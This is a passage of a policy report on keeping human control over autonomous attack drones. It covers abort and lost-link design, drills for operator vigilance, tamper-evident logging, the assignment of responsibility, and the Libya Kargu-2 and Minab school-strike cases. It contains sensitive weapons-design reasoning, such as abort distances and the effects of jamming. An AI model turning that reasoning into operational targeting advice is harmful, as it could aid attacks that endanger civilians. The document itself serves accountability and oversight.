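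Designers can also let the operator order the drone to disarm its warhead in the last 3 seconds before impact, when it can no longer avoid the vehicle but may still have time to do this. The impact alone could kill someone in a car, though it would probably spare people standing nearby. One control should order the drone both to turn away and to disarm, so that the operator doesn't have to choose between two buttons.

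An abort must also stay in effect. If the operator stops an attack on a combine harvester, the classifier will still give the harvester a score of 0.91 a moment later, and the drone may select it again. The drone needs to keep a record of the rejected vehicle. But it may lose track of the harvester behind trees, so a safer rule is to block every new attack within, say, 300 metres until the operator permits one.

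The abort control needs some protection from accidental presses, but not so much that it becomes slow to use. A lift-up cover is reasonable on the button that approves an attack, but it would waste time on the abort button. Pressing abort by mistake usually just means the drone has to fly another circuit.

### When the link fails

Drones often lose contact with their pilots near the target, because the enemy usually places jammers around likely targets and hills or buildings can block the signal as a drone descends. In Ukraine, a jammed drone that relies entirely on its pilot often crashes or misses. Both armies have responded with drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect, although the fibre can snag and limits their range.

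Both have also fitted drones with terminal guidance, which completes the attack after a pilot marks the target on screen. Once the video cuts out, nobody can see whether the drone is still following the right vehicle or whether civilians have arrived.

The designers of any linked drone have to decide what it does next. The main choices are these:

| Response to a lost link | Best suited to | Main danger |
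|---|---|---|
| Return to a preset point | A drone with enough battery and a safe route | The drone reveals the route, or flies over friendly troops who mistake it for an enemy |
| Loiter and wait for the signal | A brief loss behind a hill | The battery runs down within range of air defences |
| Self-destruct | Empty ground | Falling debris, if people have moved there since the last look |
| Continue against an approved target | A vehicle that a person has just identified | Nobody can react to a surrender or a passing bus |

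The last choice is the hardest to judge. Suppose the operator approves an attack when the drone is 1,000 metres from a tank, and the link fails at 400 metres. The drone arrives 13 seconds later, and in that time a bus approaching the tank at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 185 metres. But nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and it may be in the air for longer, so letting the drone fly on for 13 seconds without a link is not obviously worse than firing a shell.

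Continuing an attack is defensible if the operator approved that particular vehicle as the target, the drone has tracked it without interruption, and the approval expires after a few seconds. If a tank disappears behind a barn, the drone should break off the attack, because the vehicle that emerges may be a tractor. The drone should never replace a lost target with another of the same type.

A veto provides no such approval. If the enemy jams the link before the operator has answered, the drone must not treat the silence as consent. The hypothetical drone is required to break off after 2 seconds without a signal. It covers 60 metres while it waits and needs another 100 to turn and stay clear, so if the link fails within about 160 metres of the target, the drone cannot turn away in time and the attack goes ahead despite the rule.

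The link can also fail in only one direction. If video still arrives but commands do not get through, the operator appears to be in control when they are not. The drone should therefore confirm several times a second that it is receiving the station's signal, and the screen should warn the operator as soon as the confirmations stop. A frozen picture can also mislead the operator, so the screen should show how old the picture is.

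### The argument that waiting loses the drone

Many officers would object that these precautions increase drone losses. A drone that circles while it waits for an answer gives air defences more time to shoot it down, and its transmissions can help the enemy find it. Hepworth and colleagues add that as each soldier becomes responsible for more robots, close human control limits what the robots can do.

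For a slow drone, part of the argument fails because asking for approval need not delay the attack. The drone can begin its approach as soon as it selects the vehicle and ask for approval on the way. If the operator approves within 29 seconds, the attack happens at the same time as it would have without the request.

A faster drone with the same ability to turn leaves the operator less time to stop an attack. If it dives at 90 metres a second, it must receive the abort command at least 643 metres before the target. If it selects the vehicle at 1,000 metres, the operator has about 4 seconds, which is too little time for meaningful approval.

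Supporters of autonomy also cite air defence, but this example supports autonomy for interceptors more than for drones that search for targets. Hawley, despite decades of criticising how the Army used Patriot, accepts that only a highly automated system can cope with many ballistic missiles at once, and that operators who intervene too much could make the defence fail. Defenders cannot choose when to respond to an incoming missile, whereas the commander of a loitering drone can usually wait, attack later or send something else.

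Under heavy jamming, a rule that requires a link to a supervisor will sometimes let an enemy tank escape and go on to kill soldiers on the commander's own side. The commander can reduce this risk with relay drones or optical fibre, or use an unsupervised drone where strict limits on area and time make a mistake unlikely. But the commander cannot reasonably count a supervisor as a safeguard when planning a flight through jamming that will probably cut the supervisor off.

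### Signs that supervision has become a formality

After 2003, an American general asked Hawley's organisation how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance. The US military has long required "positive human control" over such systems, but in Hawley's experience people often thought "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough.

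A unit can detect this from its records before an accident happens. An approval rate means little unless it is compared with the share of marks that are right. In an evacuated valley where 98% of marks are right, an operator who approves 95 out of 100 may be doing a good job. On the busy road, where only about 49 of the 100 marks are right, an operator with the same approval rate would have approved at least 46 attacks on civilian vehicles.

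Decision times can also indicate whether operators are examining targets carefully. If operators spend 3 seconds on a clear picture of a tank and 3 seconds on a blurred shape beside a barn, they are probably not examining either. Outsiders have argued about review times in Gaza, where early reports said Israeli officers had only seconds to check targets from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong. Reliable records of how long each officer looked could help settle the dispute.

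Other signs are easier to spot by talking to operators, who may be unable to remember the last time anyone stopped an attack, or may say that they would have to justify a veto but not an approval. If a commander scolds an operator for mistakenly stopping an attack on a tank, operators will veto fewer attacks the following week, including ones they should stop.

Units can test all this with drills, provided the operators do not know when one is coming. On a simulator that looks like the normal control station, an instructor can:

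- plant a harvester labelled "armoured vehicle" among real tanks;
- start four attacks at once and count how many the operator examines;
- freeze the video and time how long the operator takes to notice;
- block outgoing commands while the picture still works;
- have the most junior person in the room call a halt, and see whether the attack stops.

The instructor can find a serious problem with only a few planted mistakes, because an operator who catches half of them has a 3% chance of missing five in a row. The drills should also include correct marks, just as the commanders' test includes sound flight plans.

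If most operators in a unit fail the drill, retraining them individually is unlikely to be enough. The unit should first repeat the drill with fewer drones per person, a longer approach or a hidden label. If the operators still miss the harvester, the commander should plan flights as if no one were supervising the drones.

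## Recording, investigating and disclosing what happened

A drill can only suggest how operators will behave in a real attack. After an attack, investigators depend on records made at the time, and the drone that took the pictures has usually exploded.

### What to record

Under its written requirements, the hypothetical drone must send the operator's station a record of each selection, including the software version, and the station must store it with the operator's commands. Investigators can use these records to see what the drone selected. To work out why nobody stopped the attack, they also need the settings loaded before launch, the state of the link in each direction and a copy of what the operator's screen displayed.

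The clocks on the drone and at the control station have to be synchronized. If the station's clock is two seconds slow, an abort command that was sent too late can look like one that the drone received in time and failed to follow.

A version number is weak evidence of which software was running, because someone can load the wrong file under the right name. The station should also store a hash of the file, a short number calculated from its contents that changes if even one parameter changes. Hashes can protect the log as well. If *H* is the hash calculation, each entry gets

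*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*).

Anyone who deletes an embarrassing log entry must recalculate every later hash to hide the deletion, but the final hash will then no longer match the copy that the station sent to an office outside the unit.

None of this takes much storage. An uncompressed colour picture 200 pixels square takes up 120 kilobytes, so one picture a second during a 33-second approach comes to about 4 megabytes. The station should also keep the label and score of every vehicle that the drone passed over, because without them nobody can work out how often the classifier errs in use.

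### When the recorder explodes

A drone that flies without a link can't send any of this. An airliner's crash-proof recorder weighs several kilograms, which is too much for a small drone. A loitering munition's wreckage also usually lies in enemy territory. An ordinary memory chip sometimes survives, as one did in Zaporizhzhia, but investigators can't count on it.

The drone could send a short message just before its dive. Radio silence protects a drone from discovery while it searches, but matters much less once it is 14 seconds from exploding. A few hundred bytes would be enough for the time, position, label and score, though jamming may block the message. A second drone could instead film the attack and bring back the recording, if the military can spare one and the enemy doesn't shoot it down.

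If neither is possible, the unit should at least store the exact software, settings and signed order before launch. Investigators can then run the software on pictures of the same field from another aircraft. The result is approximate, because a slightly different angle could move a score from 0.92 to 0.88, below the threshold. A commander who knows that nobody can reconstruct an attack afterwards has another reason not to launch near civilians.

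The military may not know that such a drone hit a tractor, so reports from residents, journalists or aid workers should be enough to start an inquiry.

### A sample log

In this example, an operator is supervising two drones and can stop either. One of them selects the tracked tractor in the ploughed field.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 13:55:00 | Station | Order 31 loaded: area C, 14:05 to 14:25, "armoured vehicle", threshold 0.9; model 3.2, hash matches |
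| 14:05:00 | Both | Launch; clocks agree within 0.1 seconds |
| 14:18:00 | Drone | Vehicle 17 selected at 1,000 metres: armoured 0.92, civilian 0.06, other 0.02; inside area; picture attached |
| 14:18:01 | Station | Alert on screen; operator watching the other drone |
| 14:18:09 | Station | Operator switches to this drone |
| 14:18:14 | Drone | 580 metres to target; armoured 0.93; picture attached |
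| 14:18:29 | Drone | Last abort point; link working both ways; no abort received |
| 14:18:33 | Station | Signal ends |

The software mislabelled the vehicle, but someone has to look at the pictures or visit the field to establish that. Investigators can then find the cause by rerunning model 3.2 on the first picture with grass in place of the soil. The operator had about 15 seconds with a clear picture and a working link, and did not press the control. Investigators can't tell from the log whether the operator mistook the tractor for a tank or was still thinking about the other drone, so someone has to ask the operator, preferably the same day.

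The next table gives the evidence that would point to each of four causes.

| Cause | Evidence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training fault | The score depends on the soil, and the training pictures include no tracked tractors | The chief engineer if nobody recorded the gap; the official who released the drone if that official knew of it and set no limit |
| Bad limit | Area C includes farmland that the drone's operating limits exclude | The commander; the releasing official if the limits never mentioned farmland |
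| Operator error | Clear picture, enough time, working link, no abort | The operator; the commander if the operator had too many drones or too little training |
| Lost link | The station sent an abort and the drone never confirmed it | The chief engineer if the drone had room to break off and didn't; the commander if jamming was likely and the plan relied on the operator |

An incident can have several causes. In the sample log, better training pictures, a smaller area or a more alert operator could each have saved the driver. Investigators should therefore check every row of the table and not stop at the operator, whose mistake is the easiest to see.

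### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some autonomous weapons do. By his argument, the engineers in the tractor case did not choose the target and could not predict the drone's choice, and the commander ordered an attack on tanks. The drone chose the tractor, but nobody can meaningfully blame or punish a drone. If war is acceptable only when someone can answer for wrongful deaths, armies should not use such weapons. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, add that accountability has long deterred people from causing harm, so weakening it may lead to more harm.

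The main reply is that people are responsible for the risks they chose to take. A commander who fires a shell into fog is responsible for that decision even without knowing where the shell will land. Likewise, the official who accepted a 2% false alarm rate is responsible for accepting it, and the commander is responsible for sending a drone with that rate over a farm.

The reply is convincing if those people knew the risk or should have known it, but less so if each made a small, understandable mistake and only the combination was deadly. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) accordingly treats meaningful human control as a precondition for meaningful responsibility. Under the UN draft's rule that responsibility stays with people, a court would know whose conduct to examine but might not find anyone blameworthy.

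Criminal law leaves a further gap because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough. An honest mistake about the tractor would probably not lead to a conviction. The state could still owe compensation if the attack was unlawful, and the army could still dismiss a careless officer. The same gap exists with conventional weapons, such as when a shell falls short. It is larger with autonomous drones if nobody has signed to accept the risks, but a military can largely prevent this before launch.

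### Libya: a capability without a record of its use

The Kargu-2 case shows how little outsiders can establish without a log. In its 2021 report on the attacks, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described weapons including the Kargu-2 as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

That sentence describes what the drones could do. The panel did not identify a specific occasion when a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or say that one had killed anybody while doing so. The manufacturer, STM, says an operator has to approve an attack. Both accounts could be true if the drone had an autonomous mode that nobody switched on.

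Investigators can rarely tell from wreckage whether a drone with both a radio and an autonomous mode was operating autonomously. The Zaporizhzhia drone was an easier case because it had no radio. In the Libya case, investigators would have needed to know which mode was selected at launch and what commands were sent during the flight, and only the people who flew the drones would have had that information.

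### Minab: a dispute about targeting software

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The dispute is about software that helped people choose targets, not about an attack by an autonomous drone.

Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Ardent (2026) reports in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* that a UN fact-finding mission gave the same figures, attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. An initial US military inquiry also found American forces likely responsible. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that President Trump said in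 June, "I don't think it was us".

The best-supported cause is an outdated record. US military intelligence had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one updated the database.

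AI's role is less clear. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Palantir's Maven Smart System had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources. According to Kalinin's summary of the Bloomberg report in *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

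In March, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign had blamed human analysts instead. They said the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, and the software may then have carried it into the strike plan faster than anyone checked it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue for roughly this reading and add that AI makes legal responsibility harder to attribute but does not remove it. It is unknown whether Maven's recommendation made any difference.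 To find out, investigators would need to know whether commanders had already planned to hit the site, what image date the screen displayed and how long each reviewer looked.

Another allegation would make responsibility easier to trace. CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed database warnings that target intelligence was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). If this is true, people had information that should have stopped them and went ahead anyway, and who gave the final approval matters less. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human gave it, which is likely, but Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,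 critics warn*).

### What Congress could obtain

Military investigators interviewed people involved in the strike and submitted their findings to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual full review of the imagery and other intelligence. One US official told CNN that the independent inquiry had replaced that review, while another source said both could have been done at the same time.

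The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, 25 senators wrote to the Pentagon that Congress still had not received it (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked for the complete report, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all within a week. The Pentagon told Reuters that the investigation was ongoing. Kaine (2026), one of the senators, also asked who still had to sign off on the investigation report and how an analyst can formally report a doubt about a target.

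In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the November elections, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date. Outsiders had named the dead but had not been able to establish what the targeting staff saw on their screens.

The same failure could happen with the hypothetical drone if the commander bases its search area on a seven-year-old record. The attack may then be wrong even if the flight log is entirely accurate. The order should therefore include the source and date of the intelligence behind it, any warning that was dismissed, and the name of the person who dismissed it.

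### Who can see what

Most arguments about secrecy treat disclosure as all or nothing, though a military can give different people different parts of the record.

| Information | Investigators | Parliament | Other states | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies on use and approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approvals, refusals and waivers | Full files | Names of weapons and reasons | Yearly totals | Yearly totals |
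| Wrongful attacks | Full logs | Findings and causes, in closed session if necessary | Findings, for the victims' state; fault warnings, for states with the same drone | Totals, deaths and corrective action |
| Error rates by vehicle and condition | Yes | In closed session | Buyers only | No |
| Software, threshold and training pictures | Yes | Only if an inquiry needs them | Partners, under agreement | No |

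The secrecy objection is strong for the bottom two rows. An enemy who learned that the classifier misses tanks on tarmac would park its tanks there, and one who knew which jamming signal blocks an abort would use it. Secrecy also protects intelligence sources, which an investigation report may reveal.

The security argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rest. Knowing that officials approved four weapons last year, refused one and waived the review of another would not help an enemy hide its tanks. In a country with a single drone programme, even a total could reveal that a weapon is about to enter service, so a year's delay may be reasonable, but publishing nothing is hard to justify on security grounds.

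Incident totals are hard to interpret without the number of flights and a record of investigations. Three wrongful attacks in 40 flights would be alarming, while three in 4,000 would be a much better record. Even zero in 40 flights offers little reassurance, because by the 3/*n* rule it is consistent with a true rate as high as 7.5%. A military that never investigates will also report zero. Militaries should therefore publish how many allegations they received, investigated and confirmed, along with the number of flights, or a range if that number is secret.

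With partial disclosure, the public would learn that a drone killed a tractor driver and that the army changed its rules, but would have to trust someone else to check the log. That person needs access to everything and must be independent of the unit, and preferably also of the command that wants to keep using the drone.

### Returning findings to the engineers

A full inquiry can take months, but a warning about tractors should reach every unit the same day. The warning can be an instruction to commanders not to use the drone over ploughed fields until further notice. If it has to wait until investigators have decided whom to blame, other units will repeat the mistake. Civil aviation keeps safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones partly for this reason and partly because people speak more openly if their answers won't be used to punish them.

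The engineers then need the pictures, with checked labels, and the corrected classifier has to go back through testing. The engineers should also receive reports of the attacks that operators stopped, which provide evidence of errors without anyone being harmed. If operators stop three out of four wrongful attacks, a unit that reports only the attacks that did harm discards three-quarters of the evidence.

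A correction can bring new risks. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare target lists with public maps and flag conflicts for human review. Such a check might well have flagged the school. But staff who expected Maven to find old data may trust the new check just as readily when it flags nothing. An enemy could also list a barracks online as a school, so a conflict should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic decision.

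### Transfer and retirement

A state that gives or sells the drone to another state should also provide its operating limits, known gaps, incident history and training course, along with the means to read its logs. The recipient needs these for its own legal review. It must also test the drone in its own surroundings, since a classifier trained on dry fields may fail over rice paddies. The contract should require each state to warn the other of problems for as long as either flies the drone. The seller may refuse to share the training images, but before the sale it should disclose known errors, such as mistaking tractors for tanks.

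When a military retires its drones, it has to account for every airframe, remove the warheads and wipe the memory of any drones that leave its custody. But it should archive each version of the software that flew, along with the logs, the test results and a computer that can still run the software. At 50 megabytes a version, even weekly updates add less than 3 gigabytes a year. The archive should last for decades, because the statute of the International Criminal Court sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes.

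Software often stays in use longer than the aircraft it first ran on. If engineers put the old classifier into a new drone, the incident file should go with it, because the new drone will probably misclassify tractors in mud too.
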